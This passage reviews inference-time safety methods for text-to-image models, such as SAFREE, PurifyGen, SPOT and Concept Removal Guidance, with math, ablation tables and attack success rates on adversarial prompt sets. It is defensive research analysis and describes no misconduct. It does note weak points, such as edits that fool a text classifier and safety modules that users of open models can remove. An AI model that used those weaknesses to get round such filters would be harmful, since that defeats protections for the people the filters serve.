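Editing an embedding can remove part of a word's meaning, while a text edit has to keep or drop the whole word. Suppose the embedding row for "killed" is (4, 3) and the first coordinate represents violence. An editor can replace that row with its residual, (0, 3). The generator still receives a row in that position, so the sentence has no gap. But (0, 3) isn't the embedding of any particular word, so it's hard to predict what the generator will draw in place of the killing.

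### SAFREE's two projections

SAFREE edits each flagged token in two steps. It first removes the component of the token's embedding **p** that lies in the concept subspace, which leaves the residual (*I* − *P*)**p**. It then projects this residual onto the span of the prompt's own embeddings, which contains every vector that a combination of them can produce. If *Q* is the matrix for this second projection, the new embedding is

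*Q*(*I* − *P*)**p**.

Yoon and colleagues included the second step to keep the edited embedding close to the kind of input the original prompt provided. They argue that random or empty replacements disrupt the links between words and make the pictures worse.

But the second step can restore part of what the first removed. Suppose the banned idea lies along (1, 0) and all the prompt's embeddings lie along (1, 1). The first step turns the token (1, 1) into (0, 1). The second moves (0, 1) to the nearest point on the prompt's line, which is (0.5, 0.5). Half of the banned component has returned, and the edited token points in the same direction as the original at half the length.

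If there is a single banned direction **c** of length 1, SAFREE removes a fraction ‖*Q***c**‖² of the component, which is the squared length of the part of **c** that lies inside the prompt's span. In the example, *Q***c** is (0.5, 0.5), so SAFREE removes half. If the prompt contains the banned phrase itself, **c** should lie almost entirely inside the span, so SAFREE should remove nearly all of the component. If the prompt only hints at the idea, more of **c** may lie outside the span, in which case SAFREE removes less.

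Repeating the two steps would turn (0.5, 0.5) into (0.25, 0.25), then (0.125, 0.125), and so on towards zero. In this example, zero is the only vector that is both free of the banned idea and inside the prompt's span, so SAFREE has to compromise.

### How many denoising steps use the edit?

SAFREE doesn't use the edited embedding throughout image generation. It compares the original embedding with the projected one and calculates

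*t*′ = γ × sigmoid(1 − cos(**p**, **p**_proj)),

where sigmoid(*x*) is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The generator uses the edited embedding for the steps up to *t*′, rounded to a whole number, and the original embedding for the rest. A bigger difference between the two embeddings therefore means more edited steps.

Yoon and colleagues set γ to 10. If the two embeddings point the same way, the cosine is 1 and *t*′ is 10 × 0.5 = 5. If they point in opposite directions, the cosine is −1 and *t*′ is about 8.8. The rule therefore always gives between 5 and 9 steps, even though it is meant to leave safe prompts nearly unchanged. SAFREE leaves a prompt completely unedited only if it flags none of the prompt's tokens.

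The printed rule also seems too weak for harmful prompts. Yoon and colleagues used 100 denoising steps in their speed tests, so the original, harmful prompt would have guided at least 91 of them. The rule could still work if the first few steps settled the content, but they may not. Xie and colleagues tried starting their own edit at different points in a 100-step process, and starting about 20 steps in still removed nudity from their example pictures. If the content can still change that late, the harmful prompt should be able to bring the nudity back. SAFREE's software may therefore count the steps differently from the formula.

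SAFREE also adjusts the image while it is being generated. It compares the generator's internal features under the original and edited prompts and weakens some of the broad patterns that the edited prompt has strengthened. These patterns govern layout, colour and style.

### What SAFREE achieved

For nudity prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAFREE reduced the attack success rate from 17.8% to 3.4% on I2P, but only from 95.7% to 58.5% on MMA-Diffusion. The average CLIPScore for ordinary COCO captions barely changed, from 31.3 to 31.1, and TIFA, the question-answering measure, fell from 0.803 to 0.790.

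MACE, which changes the generator's weights, was safer than SAFREE on all five sets of harmful prompts. For example, it allowed only 18.3% of the MMA-Diffusion attacks. But its CLIPScore for COCO captions fell to 29.4 and its TIFA score to 0.711, while SAFREE did much less damage to ordinary requests.

The ablation tests show how much of this comes from projecting the flagged tokens instead of simply blanking them.

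| Version of SAFREE | Attack success, P4D | Attack success, MMA-Diffusion | FID, COCO | CLIPScore, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank the flagged tokens | 43.0% | 51.2% | 37.6 | 30.9 |
| Project them | 41.7% | 59.7% | 36.5 | 31.1 |
| Project, with the step rule | 46.1% | 59.8% | 36.1 | 31.1 |
| Project, with the picture correction | 41.0% | 58.8% | 42.2 | 30.7 |
| Full system | 38.4% | 58.5% | 36.4 | 31.1 |

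Projection was slightly safer than blanking on P4D but 8.5 percentage points worse on MMA-Diffusion. Even the full system let through more MMA-Diffusion attacks than blanking did. This may be partly because the full system restores some of the banned component, while blanking leaves nothing to restore.

In return, projection raised the COCO CLIPScore by 0.2 and improved FID by 1.1. These gains are small, but projection's main advantage should be that it keeps the harmless part of a harmful prompt, and COCO captions are a poor test of that. Yoon and colleagues show this advantage in example pictures but don't measure it across their harmful prompts.

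SAFREE also worked on newer generators without any training. On MMA-Diffusion prompts, it cut the attack success rate from 50.1% to 16.9% with SDXL and from 52.8% to 16.5% with Stable Diffusion 3. It was less effective with the video generator CogVideoX. GPT-4o judged 80.1% of the videos from violent prompts unsafe without SAFREE and 59.0% with it. For sexual prompts, the unsafe share fell from 75.8% to 30.3%.

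### Other artists' styles changed too

Yoon and colleagues also used SAFREE to remove an artist's style, which shows more directly what happens to neighbouring ideas. They banned "Van Gogh", generated pictures from prompts for his style and the styles of four other famous artists, and asked GPT-4o to match each picture to one of five artists' names.

SAFREE reduced how often GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh's style from 95% without protection to 35%, while the best of four rival methods reduced it only to 65%. But SAFREE also lowered recognition of the other artists from 95% to 85%, while all four rivals kept it at 90% or higher. It changed the pictures in those artists' styles more than the rivals did, with an LPIPS distance from the originals of 0.31, compared with 0.05 to 0.13.

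Some of this could be expected from the formulas. SAFREE's token rule compares words only with others in the same prompt, so it can flag a word in a request for a Picasso. The step rule then applies the edit for at least five steps. The user would usually still get a Picasso, though perhaps with a different composition.

### PurifyGen's pull towards clean concepts

Removing harm leaves open what should replace it. PurifyGen's answer is to strengthen whatever the flagged token has in common with its list of clean concepts. The intended edit is

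**p*** = (*I* − *P*_C)**p** + *P*_R**p**,

where *P*_C projects onto the toxic concepts and *P*_R onto the clean ones. Cao and colleagues print the first term incorrectly. They build a matrix that projects onto the directions free of toxic content, then subtract that projection from the token, which would keep the toxic part and discard everything else. Their text clearly describes the opposite, so their software presumably does too.

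Suppose the toxic axis is (1, 0, 0), the clean axis is (0, 1, 0) and the token is (4, 1, 3). Removing the toxic part gives (0, 1, 3), and adding the clean part gives (0, 2, 3), which doubles the original clean component. If the token were (4, 0, 3), its clean part would be zero, so adding it would have no effect. PurifyGen can therefore emphasise a safe meaning that the token already has, but it can't supply a missing one, such as something for the man to do instead of getting killed.

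The pull can also bring back harm if the two lists overlap. If the clean axis were (0.6, 0.8, 0), the clean part of (4, 1, 3) would be (1.92, 2.56, 0), and the edited token would be (1.92, 3.56, 3), with almost half of the toxic component restored. Overlap is likely because opposites such as "nude" and "clothed" appear in similar sentences. Removing the toxic part after adding the clean part would avoid this.

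Cao and colleagues report lower attack success rates than SAFREE's on all five sets of nudity prompts, but some of their figures for SAFREE differ from the original ones.

| Prompt set | No protection | SAFREE, as Yoon and colleagues report it | SAFREE, as Cao and colleagues report it | PurifyGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 17.8% | 3.4% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| P4D | 98.7% | 38.4% | 41.2% | 37.7% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 83.1% | 11.4% | 29.5% | 12.6% |
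| MMA-Diffusion | 95.7% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 55.3% |
| UnlearnDiffAtk | 69.7% | 28.2% | 28.2% | 17.4% |

On Ring-A-Bell, PurifyGen looks far better than SAFREE with one set of figures and slightly worse with the other. PurifyGen has a large advantage under both sets only on UnlearnDiffAtk.

In an ablation test of PurifyGen without the pull, the attack success rate was 29.5% on Ring-A-Bell and 41.2% on P4D, the same figures Cao and colleagues give for SAFREE. The FID scores also match. Cao and colleagues may have used this reduced version of PurifyGen as a stand-in for SAFREE, which would explain the disagreement with the original results.

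The pull seems useful. Adding it lowered the rate from 29.5% to 12.6% on Ring-A-Bell, by 3.5 points on P4D and by 4.5 points on MMA-Diffusion. It also raised the COCO CLIPScore from 29.1 to 30.1. The pull alone gave about the same safety as removal alone, possibly because reducing a token to its clean part already removes most of its toxic part.

### Subtracting a learned amount

Embedding Sanitizer learns what to subtract instead of projecting. If a token has the embedding **e**, the toxic embedding **t** and the score *s*, the edited embedding is

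**e** − α*s***t**.

The provider chooses the strength α. At α = 0 the prompt doesn't change, and larger values remove more.

Training aims to turn "nude" into "dressed", with α effectively set to 1. Qiu and colleagues then set α to 3 for normal use. If "nude" were (4, 3) and "dressed" were (1, 3), the networks would learn to subtract (3, 0). With α at 3, this is subtracted three times, giving (−5, 3), which is well past "dressed" in the direction away from "nude". In their example pictures, people wore more clothes as α increased, while harmless pictures changed slightly in layout.

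On I2P, Embedding Sanitizer reduced harmful detections by an average of 74.8% across the seven categories. It worked best on sexual content, at 90.2%, and worst on illegal activity, at 66.5%. Nudity is easier to describe with a single pair of opposites than crime is, which may explain part of the gap. The average reduction on three sets of sexual attack prompts was 91.7%.

Qiu and colleagues also tested POSI, the language model that rewrites prompts, in one of the few direct comparisons between embedding edits and text edits. POSI reduced harmful detections by 34.2% on I2P and 39.5% on the attack prompts. On COCO captions, the CLIPScore was 31.31 without protection, 31.00 with Embedding Sanitizer and 30.08 with POSI. Embedding Sanitizer therefore did better on both safety and ordinary prompts, but its inventors ran the test. POSI is also an early rewriter built on a small language model,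 and a recent model with good instructions might do much better.

The two approaches can also work together. Adding POSI to Embedding Sanitizer raised the reduction on MMA-Diffusion from 85.2% to 89.8% but lowered the COCO CLIPScore from 31.00 to 30.08, the same score as POSI alone.

A penalty in Embedding Sanitizer's training limits how much it changes harmless prompts. Without the penalty, Embedding Sanitizer reduced harmful detections on MMA-Diffusion by 96.1%, but the COCO CLIPScore dropped to 27.07. With ten times the default penalty, the CLIPScore was 31.25, but harmful detections fell by only 48.0%.

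Anyone with a copy of an open model could remove the system, so Qiu and colleagues also trained a text encoder to produce the cleaned embeddings itself. This version reduced harmful detections on the attack prompts by 81.2%, about ten percentage points less than the separate system, and its CLIPScore on COCO was 30.79. It has no adjustable α, and a determined user could still replace the encoder.

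### Adjusting tokens until the classifier accepts them

PromptSan-Modify, by Xie and colleagues, uses its harm classifier both to find the harmful tokens and to edit their embeddings. It moves each flagged token's embedding a small distance in the direction that lowers the classifier's loss, and repeats this ten times. The embeddings of unflagged tokens stay fixed.

Attackers use the same procedure to fool classifiers, but here the provider runs it. It has the same weakness, because a small change can alter a classifier's output without altering the generated image. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that an edited prompt can pass the text classifier and still produce a harmful picture.

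PromptSan-Suffix adds 20 learned embeddings, which don't correspond to words, to the end of a flagged prompt. Each group of harms, such as violence and blood, has its own suffix. Training finds the ten suffix positions that most affect an image classifier's verdict on the resulting pictures, then adjusts them using the text classifier's gradients. A service can then attach the finished suffix, which is faster than optimising each new prompt.

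CLIP's causal mask prevents the suffix from changing the row for "killed", which comes before it. The generator still receives that harmful row, so the suffix has to draw the generator's attention away from it.

Both versions removed most detected nudity. On I2P, NudeNet found 659 exposed body parts in pictures from unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, 43 with PromptSan-Modify and 38 with PromptSan-Suffix. It found 77 with MACE, the best rival method. The token edits did not use NudeNet, so these results are good evidence that the edits did more than fool the text classifier. On COCO captions, PromptSan's CLIPScore was 30.70, in the middle of the five rival methods' range of 29.41 to 31.29.

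Editing more tokens made PromptSan-Modify less effective. The number of exposed body parts rose from 43 to 92 when the share of the total gradient score used to select tokens increased from 0.1 to 0.5, and was 71 when the system could edit every token. One possible reason is that many tiny changes spread across the prompt can be enough to pass the classifier while leaving the harmful word close to its original embedding. Concentrating the edit on one or two tokens requires a larger change in each.

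Combining the two versions didn't help either. Modifying the tokens and then adding the suffix left 47 exposed body parts, while adding the suffix first left 201. Xie and colleagues suggest that the suffix confuses the text classifier, which then guides the token edit poorly.

### Removing only the concepts a classifier has identified

*InGuard* uses a classifier to choose which banned phrases to remove, because using a long list of them can damage harmless words. The system has 34 phrases: 13 about pornography, 11 about gore, and an English and a Chinese name for each of five cartoon characters that a provider might not want to reproduce. If the classifier detects gore but no pornography, the edit uses only the 11 gore phrases. If it detects Elsa from *Frozen*, the edit uses only her two names.

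The editing component, SAGE, also reverses SAFREE's order. It first projects the token onto the prompt's span and then removes the banned part, so the new embedding is (*I* − *P*)*Q***p**. In the earlier example, the first step leaves (1, 1) unchanged and the second turns it into (0, 1). No banned component remains, but the result lies outside the prompt's span.

SAGE mixes each token's original and projected embeddings, using more of the projected one for tokens that score higher. A token exactly at the threshold gets half of each. SAFREE instead applies the full edit to a token or none, so a tiny difference in score can change whether the token is edited.

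The researchers compared SAGE with SAFREE on five recent generators, including Qwen-Image and FLUX.2, using prompts that their classifier had flagged. A vision-language model judged the pictures. Depending on the generator, SAGE made 29.9% to 67.6% of the originally unsafe pictures safe, compared with 21.4% to 58.2% for SAFREE. SAGE changed the meaning of 1.2% to 7.5% of the harmless pictures, compared with 2.6% to 10.0% for SAFREE. SAGE did better on both measures for every generator. However, the researchers note that an edit counted as successful if the picture was safe, even if it lost the rest of the request.

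InGuard's headline safety rate of 97.9% to 98.8% is for the whole system, which also blocks the most dangerous prompts and stops generation midway if a detector finds harm in the unfinished picture. Every blocked request counts as safe. The edit alone fixed at most about two thirds of the unsafe pictures, so much of the remaining safety must come from blocking. The reported 57.5% to 73.5% reduction in disturbance to harmless requests is also for the whole system. It compares InGuard with a conventional pair of filters that refuse anything they flag, so it doesn't measure how much SAGE improves on SAFREE.

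The classifier can also be a weak point because it identifies only one character per prompt. If a user asks for Elsa and SpongeBob together, SAGE removes one and leaves the other for the later detector to catch.

### Blurring part of the picture instead

*Disciplined Diffusion* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the prompt's embedding to detect harm but edits the picture. The system compares the embedding with its nearest neighbours among stored harmful and harmless prompts. If the prompt looks harmful, the system generates a provisional picture that the user doesn't see and divides its latent into patches. It adds noise to one patch at a time and checks whether the picture becomes less similar to the harmful neighbours. If it does, that patch probably contains some of the harm. The system then blurs only the patches with the largest effect.

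This avoids having to find every row that holds the harmful meaning. However, the system compares the picture's CLIP embedding with text embeddings that have passed through an extra network. The researchers trained that network only on text, so its output may no longer line up well with CLIP's image embeddings.

The method removed 96.7% to 99.7% of detected nudity on four sets of prompts, the best result in every comparison. In an ablation test on one of these sets, the full system removed only 92.8%, compared with 99.5% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. At the chosen setting, Stable Diffusion's own safety checker still flagged the pictures produced by 14% to 20% of the harmful prompts as unsafe. Blurring may hide body parts from NudeNet while leaving the picture recognisably sexual.

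It's also unclear what image the user would receive. The equations describe a blur, but Zhang and colleagues say their example pictures are new compositions with clothed figures and no blurring. A blur would leave the rest of the scene unchanged, while a new composition might change all of it. The CLIPScore for COCO captions, 24.45 with protection and 24.56 without, doesn't show which happens because most of those captions shouldn't trigger the edit.

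### Finer control, but no readable change

Editing the embedding gives a provider control that deleting or swapping words can't. The provider can remove part of a word's meaning, strengthen the edit for a user who repeatedly requests harmful pictures, or apply it during only some denoising steps.

Editing the text has an advantage over editing the embedding when a word's meaning has spread to other tokens. Encoding the prompt again without "killed" removes every trace of the word, while an embedding edit has to change every row that holds some of its meaning. With CLIP, the end marker's row alone is often enough to produce a picture that matches the prompt, so an edit limited to the harmful words' own rows could leave much of the harmful request in place.

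Embedding edits also require access to the generator's internals, so a company that sends prompts to someone else's API can usually change only the text.

The user can't read an embedding edit. If a system that edits the words changes "a man gets killed" to "a man gets hugged", the user can see the new prompt and object to it. After an embedding edit, the prompt still reads "a man gets killed", and the change consists of hundreds of altered numbers. Embedding Sanitizer's scores can show that it edited "killed", but not what the new embedding means. Looking up the nearest word wouldn't reliably help, because the new embedding may be far from every word. Even the provider would have to generate pictures from the edited embedding to find out what it means.

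## Does removing harm have to cost faithfulness?

Papers on safe image generation often say that a provider has to give up some faithfulness to get more safety. In *Inference-Only Prompt Projection for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with TV Guarantees*, their paper on the prompt editor SPOT, Lee, Yoon and Kang (2026) prove a theorem about how much the pictures change. That isn't the same as how much of the request they lose, so the theorem doesn't show that this trade-off is unavoidable, though it may seem to.

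### The bound and its proof

A generator can draw many pictures from the same prompt, so each prompt has a probability distribution over pictures. Let *G*\* be this distribution for the unprotected generator, and *G* the distribution after an intervention such as a prompt edit. A score *U*(*x*) between 0 and 1 measures how unsafe a picture *x* is. The prompt's risk, *u*, is the average of *U* over the pictures the generator might draw. If *U* is 1 for harmful pictures and 0 for all others, the risk is the probability of a harmful picture.

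Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. An event can be any set of pictures, such as all those that contain a knife. The theorem is

*u*(*G*) ≥ *u*(*G*\*) − TV(*G*, *G*\*).

The proof is simple when every picture is either harmful or not. The probability that a picture is harmful is then *u*(*G*\*) before the intervention and *u*(*G*) afterwards. TV is at least as large as the change in any event's probability, so *u*(*G*\*) − *u*(*G*) can't exceed TV.

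For a graded score, take any threshold *t* between 0 and 1. The pictures with *U* above *t* form an event, so their total probability can fall by at most TV. The average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the integral, over all *t*, of the probability that the score exceeds *t*. Therefore

*u*(*G*\*) − *u*(*G*) = ∫₀¹ [*G*\*(*U* > *t*) − *G*(*U* > *t*)] d*t* ≤ ∫₀¹ TV d*t* = TV.

Suppose a prompt has a risk of 0.7 and a provider wants to reduce it to 0.1. The bound requires 0.1 ≥ 0.7 − TV, so TV must be at least 0.6, which means at least 60% of the probability has to move from some pictures to others. The bound holds for any intervention, generator and detector, because the proof makes no assumptions about them.

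### What the bound leaves open

Total variation doesn't measure how different two pictures are. Suppose a prompt asks for a man threatening someone with a knife in a kitchen, and the unprotected generator sometimes draws a spoon instead. The probabilities below are invented.

| Picture | Unprotected | Swap the knife for a spoon | Sometimes replace the scene | Nearly always replace the scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
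| The man holds a knife | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The man holds a spoon | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| A bowl of fruit | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| TV from the unprotected generator | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Swapping the knife for a spoon keeps the man and the kitchen, while the next edit often replaces the man and the kitchen with fruit. Both edits reduce the risk to 0.1 with a total variation distance of 0.6, the smallest the bound allows. The theorem therefore requires the harmful pictures to change, but it doesn't require them to lose their subject, style or setting.

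TV can also be large when the pictures have barely changed. If an edit made every picture very slightly warmer in colour, so that no new picture exactly matched an old one, TV would be 1, its maximum, even though the risk might not change at all.

A distance that took similarity into account would measure faithfulness better. If every harmful picture were at least a distance *d* from the nearest safe one, moving 0.6 of the probability from harmful to safe pictures would give a total distance of at least 0.6*d*. When replacing a knife with a spoon is enough, *d* might be 0.05, which makes the minimum 0.03. For someone who wants a nude portrait, the nearest safe picture lacks the main thing they asked for, so *d* should be much larger. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that preserving a prompt's meaning may be incompatible with safety when the harm can't be separated from the core of the request.

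With a perfect detector, a service could achieve the smallest possible TV without editing the prompt. It would redraw each harmful picture until it got a safe one. When the risk is 0.7, this takes 1/0.3, or about 3.3, pictures on average. It brings the risk to zero with a TV of exactly 0.7, and every picture the service returns is one the generator could have drawn for the original prompt. At a risk of 0.99, the service would need 100 pictures on average.

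The bound doesn't require any damage to harmless requests either. Lee and colleagues average it over all prompts and use the result to explain why methods that alter a generator often make benign pictures worse. But suppose 10% of prompts have a risk of 0.7 and the rest have none. The average risk is 0.07, and reducing it to 0.01 requires an average TV of at least 0.06. A system can achieve this with a TV of 0.6 on each risky prompt, leaving the other 90% unchanged. If a method also changes the pictures for harmless prompts, it does so because it targets the risky ones poorly.

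### How SPOT looks for a nearby safe prompt

SPOT tries to change only risky prompts. In its ideal form, it defines a safe set containing every prompt whose risk with the unprotected generator is at most a threshold τ. It leaves prompts in this set unchanged and replaces any other prompt with the nearest one in the set. Pictures from the replacement therefore have a risk of at most τ by definition.

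SPOT measures how close two prompts are by the angle between their sentence embeddings. A cosine similarity of 0.9, for example, corresponds to an angle of 0.45 radians.

The guarantee in the paper's title applies to this ideal version. Estimating the true risk of every candidate prompt would take far too many pictures, so the working system approximates it in four steps:

1. A language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, proposes 16 rewrites that should change only the unsafe parts.
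2. The same model answers a multiple-choice question about each candidate, with A for safe and B for unsafe. If it gives these answers probabilities *p*_A and *p*_B, the estimated risk is *p*_B/(*p*_A + *p*_B).
3. SPOT chooses the candidate with the lowest value of *angle* + 20 × max(0, *estimated risk* − τ). It can repeat the search from that candidate, for up to three rounds.
4. The generator draws a picture from the chosen prompt, and a vision-language model answers the same question about the picture. SPOT accepts the picture if the estimated risk is at most τ, and otherwise tries again.

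The default τ is 0.05. A rewrite at an angle of 0.3 with an estimated risk of 0.10 scores 0.3 + 20 × 0.05 = 1.3. It loses to a rewrite at an angle of 0.8 with a risk of 0.04, which scores 0.8. The original prompt is also a candidate, with an angle of 0, so it always wins if the language model's risk estimate for it is no higher than τ.

The formula weights safety so heavily that any rewrite that meets the threshold scores higher than one with an estimated risk above about 0.21, however far its meaning is from the request. But if every attempt fails the picture check, the published algorithm still returns the last picture, so a service would have to add a refusal at that point.

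Ranking rewrites by text alone saves time. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, SPOT took 0.38 seconds per prompt this way, and 1.93 seconds when the vision-language model also scored the candidates. The text scores help predict which pictures will pass the check. In a test on 1,000 unedited harmful prompts, 4.4% of the pictures passed, compared with 58% for the 50 prompts that the language model had rated safest.

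Applying a true projection a second time changes nothing. SPOT comes fairly close to this. When Lee and colleagues ran it on its own output, 78% of the prompts stayed the same on the second pass and 91% on the third.

SPOT's instructions move its rewrites further from the nearest safe prompt. They give highest priority to a "bright, cheerful, colorful, and relaxed scene" suitable for very young children, even if that changes the original atmosphere. The picture checker also has instructions to reject anything that isn't clearly safe for toddlers. In one example, a prompt about xenophobic graffiti, which an attack had partly scrambled, became "a vibrant mural celebrating diversity and unity". The new prompt keeps the wall and the neighbourhood, but the picture would be little use to someone illustrating an article about racism.

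### Equally safe methods with different costs

Lee and colleagues compared SPOT with eleven other methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their main set of harmful prompts, CoProV2, was written by a language model and covers 723 harmful concepts. They counted a picture as inappropriate if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it, and computed CLIPScores using 3,000 ordinary COCO captions.

| Method | What it does | Inappropriate, CoProV2 | Inappropriate, I2P | CLIPScore, COCO |
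|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | – | 51% | 36% | 33.42 |
| *Safe Latent Diffusion* | Steers the denoising | 27% | 19% | 32.21 |
| ESD | Changes the weights | 22% | 25% | 27.21 |
| UCE | Changes the weights | 33% | 30% | 31.84 |
| AlignGuard | Adds trained safety modules | 7% | 11% | 32.27 |
| PNO | Adjusts the embedding and the noise | 13% | 19% | 30.36 |
| PromptGuard | Adds learned embeddings to the prompt | 7% | 12% | 27.70 |
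| SAFREE | Edits flagged embeddings | 9% | 9% | 31.99 |
| LatentGuard | Refuses flagged prompts | 6% | 16% | 33.26 |
| GuardT2I | Refuses flagged prompts | 7% | 9% | 33.20 |
| POSI | Rewrites prompts | 16% | 15% | 28.49 |
| VALOR | Rewrites flagged prompts | 16% | 18% | 33.28 |
| SPOT | Rewrites risky prompts and checks pictures | 4% | 6% | 33.36 |

POSI and VALOR have the same inappropriate rate on CoProV2, but their CLIPScores differ by almost 5 points, so the methods don't all lie on a single trade-off curve. SPOT has the lowest inappropriate rates and the highest CLIPScore of any protected system. Across the twelve methods, safer ones have slightly higher CLIPScores on average, but the correlation (about 0.2 in magnitude) is too weak to mean much.

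The gap between POSI and VALOR probably reflects how often each edits harmless captions. POSI left only 25.9% of the COCO captions unchanged, compared with 92.4% for VALOR and 97.7% for SPOT. Dividing each method's loss of CLIPScore by the share of captions it changed gives a loss per changed caption of about 6.7 points for POSI, 1.8 for VALOR and 2.6 for SPOT. SPOT's small lead over VALOR therefore seems to come from editing fewer captions rather than from gentler edits. This estimate is rough because the losses for VALOR and SPOT are only 0.14 and 0.06 points, and Lee and colleagues report no error bars.

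The table also overstates the faithfulness of the two methods that refuse prompts, because their CLIPScores cover only the captions they accepted. LatentGuard refused 13.5% of the COCO captions and GuardT2I refused 32.9%.

The CLIPScores come only from benign prompts, as in most of this research. Lee and colleagues show example pictures for harmful prompts but give no faithfulness scores for them, and the methods could rank differently on those prompts.

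Lee and colleagues also plot each method's safety against how much its pictures for COCO captions differ from the unprotected generator's, as measured by FID. Safer methods tended to produce larger differences, which they take as support for their theorem. But the theorem requires a change only for prompts whose risk falls, and COCO captions have almost no risk to remove. The trend is a pattern among current methods, and another method could be safer without changing these pictures more.

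### Turning up the strength of one method

Varying how strongly a single method intervenes gives more direct evidence of a trade-off than comparing two methods, which can differ in many other ways.

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, tested three settings of *Safe Latent Diffusion* for nudity on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Setting | Attack success, P4D | Attack success, MMA-Diffusion | CLIPScore, COCO | FID, COCO |
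|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 85.4% | 94.9% | 31.10 | – |
| Medium | 90.7% | 94.5% | 30.83 | 57.1 |
| Strong | 91.4% | 91.3% | 30.11 | 58.5 |
| Maximum | 78.8% | 88.5% | 29.31 | 62.6 |

Raising the setting from medium to maximum made attacks somewhat less successful but made ordinary pictures worse on both measures. On P4D, the weaker settings lowered the CLIPScore without making the pictures safer.

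Tan, Wang and Wang (2026) found an even clearer trade-off with *DTVI*, which pushes a prompt's whole embedding away from harmful directions and also weakens harmful features inside the denoiser. As they raised the limit on the size of the change to the embedding, the reduction in unsafe pictures grew from 68.4% to 92.9%, but FID on COCO captions rose from 15.4 to 27.7, and neither measure levelled off.

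The benefit of raising a second setting, which controls how strongly DTVI pushes the embedding, did level off. Increasing it from 0.2 to 0.6 raised the reduction in unsafe pictures from 65.8% to 86.6%, but increasing it further to 1.0 added only 0.1 percentage points. Tan and colleagues conclude that the edit had by then suppressed the dominant harmful meaning. The size limit could also explain the levelling off, because DTVI shrinks any edit that exceeds the limit back to the limit, so a stronger push then has little further effect. Raising the limit still made pictures safer, so there was evidently more harm to remove.

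Azam, Rahmani and Akhtar (2026), in *Introspective Attention Modulation for Safe Text-to-Image Generation*, found that removing harm caused almost no loss of faithfulness. At each denoising step, their method detects attention patterns that a classifier has learned to associate with harm, then adjusts the attention to weaken those patterns while keeping it close to a safe reference. They tested the method on FLUX.1-dev with an add-on trained to produce explicit pictures.

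| Setting | Pictures with nudity, I2P | Pictures with nudity, SneakyPrompt | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 56.3% | 81.5% | 30.98 |
| Light | 53.3% | 80.0% | 31.00 |
| Moderate | 45.5% | 78.0% | 30.99 |
| Strong | 39.6% | 70.5% | 31.01 |

The CLIPScores for the off and strong settings match those that Azam and colleagues give for COCO captions, so this column appears to measure benign prompts too. Safety improved at every step while the score stayed flat. But even at the strong setting, NudeNet detected nudity in about 40% of the I2P pictures, though a vision-language model classified only 1.7% as unsafe. If NudeNet is right, the settings tested removed only some of the nudity, and removing most of the rest could reduce faithfulness more.

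The loss of faithfulness also depends on the generator and the kind of edit. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) describes a method that transfers a safety direction from a language model to image generators. At higher strengths, FLUX.1 schnell became safer with little loss of similarity on safe prompts, while Z-Image lost similarity much faster. Xue and colleagues compared ways of steering FLUX.1 Dev's internal activations. At high strength, replacing the activations raised FID sharply, while pushing them away from harmful ones usually did less damage.

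### Getting more safety at the same cost

A strength curve shows the limits of one method, and a better-targeted method can exceed them. Choi and colleagues propose Concept Removal Guidance (CRG), which improves on negative prompting, a common way to steer a generator away from banned words. Negative prompting makes one noise estimate with the banned words and another with an empty prompt. At every step, it subtracts a fixed multiple of the difference between them, Δ, from the normal noise estimate. This subtraction can distort harmless pictures and still be too weak against an attack.

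CRG instead estimates how strongly the unfinished picture shows the banned idea. If this estimate, *s*, is at or below a threshold τ, CRG changes nothing. Otherwise it looks for the smallest change to the noise estimate that would bring *s* down to τ. Subtracting ωΔ lowers *s* by *k*ω‖Δ‖², where *k* is a constant, so the required amount is

ω = (*s* − τ) / (*k*‖Δ‖²).

If *s* is 5, τ is 2, *k* is 1 and ‖Δ‖² is 3, then ω is 1. Choi and colleagues multiply ω by a factor greater than 1 because this removed banned content more reliably, so the final change is larger than the minimum.

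CRG cut the attack success rate on P4D to 2.6%, compared with 33.8% for negative prompting. It also had a higher CLIPScore on COCO captions, at 30.85 against 30.49 for negative prompting. The medium setting of *Safe Latent Diffusion* had almost the same CLIPScore as CRG (30.83), but 90.7% of the attacks succeeded. When Choi and colleagues varied the settings, CRG also had a higher CLIPScore than negative prompting at the same attack success rate.

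Their results also show that a method's apparent loss of faithfulness can depend heavily on the test. In their comparison, ESD's CLIPScore was 0.29 points above the unprotected generator's, but in Lee and colleagues' table it was 6.21 points below. The two groups may have used ESD to erase different concepts.

Leaving harmless prompts alone is another way to limit the loss of faithfulness. DTVI edits every prompt, while SafeRedir edits only those it judges risky. In Tan and colleagues' tests on four sets of sexual prompts, DTVI reduced unsafe pictures by an average of 94.4% and SafeRedir by 89.2%. On COCO captions, SafeRedir's FID was only 4.4, compared with 20.5 for DTVI, and its CLIPScore was within 0.01 of the unprotected generator's. Tan and colleagues argue that editing everything is safer against new attacks, because a selective system gives no protection when it fails to recognise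 a harmful prompt. This does create a trade-off, but one that results from imperfect detection and would shrink as detectors improved.

A larger language model can also make an editor safer without a stricter threshold. When Lee and colleagues increased the size of the Qwen2.5 model in SPOT from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the inappropriate rate on CoProV2 fell from 12% to 2%. They don't report how this affected faithfulness.

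Research on ordinary image generation has found similar room for improvement. *Perception-Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* (2026) derives the best possible balance between perceptual quality and matching the prompt under classifier-free guidance, and finds that the usual way of applying guidance falls short of it.

### Strength settings on harmful prompts

Most strength curves measure faithfulness on benign prompts, but Lee and colleagues also offer some evidence about harmful ones. As they lowered SPOT's threshold from 0.5 to 0.05, fewer pictures were inappropriate, but the rewritten prompts moved further from the originals on a plot of their embeddings. Removing the harm explains some of that movement. The distances may also exaggerate how much the meaning changed, because the plotting method chooses the directions that best separate the groups of prompts. Jeon and colleagues saw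 a similar pattern when they allowed their models more rewrites.

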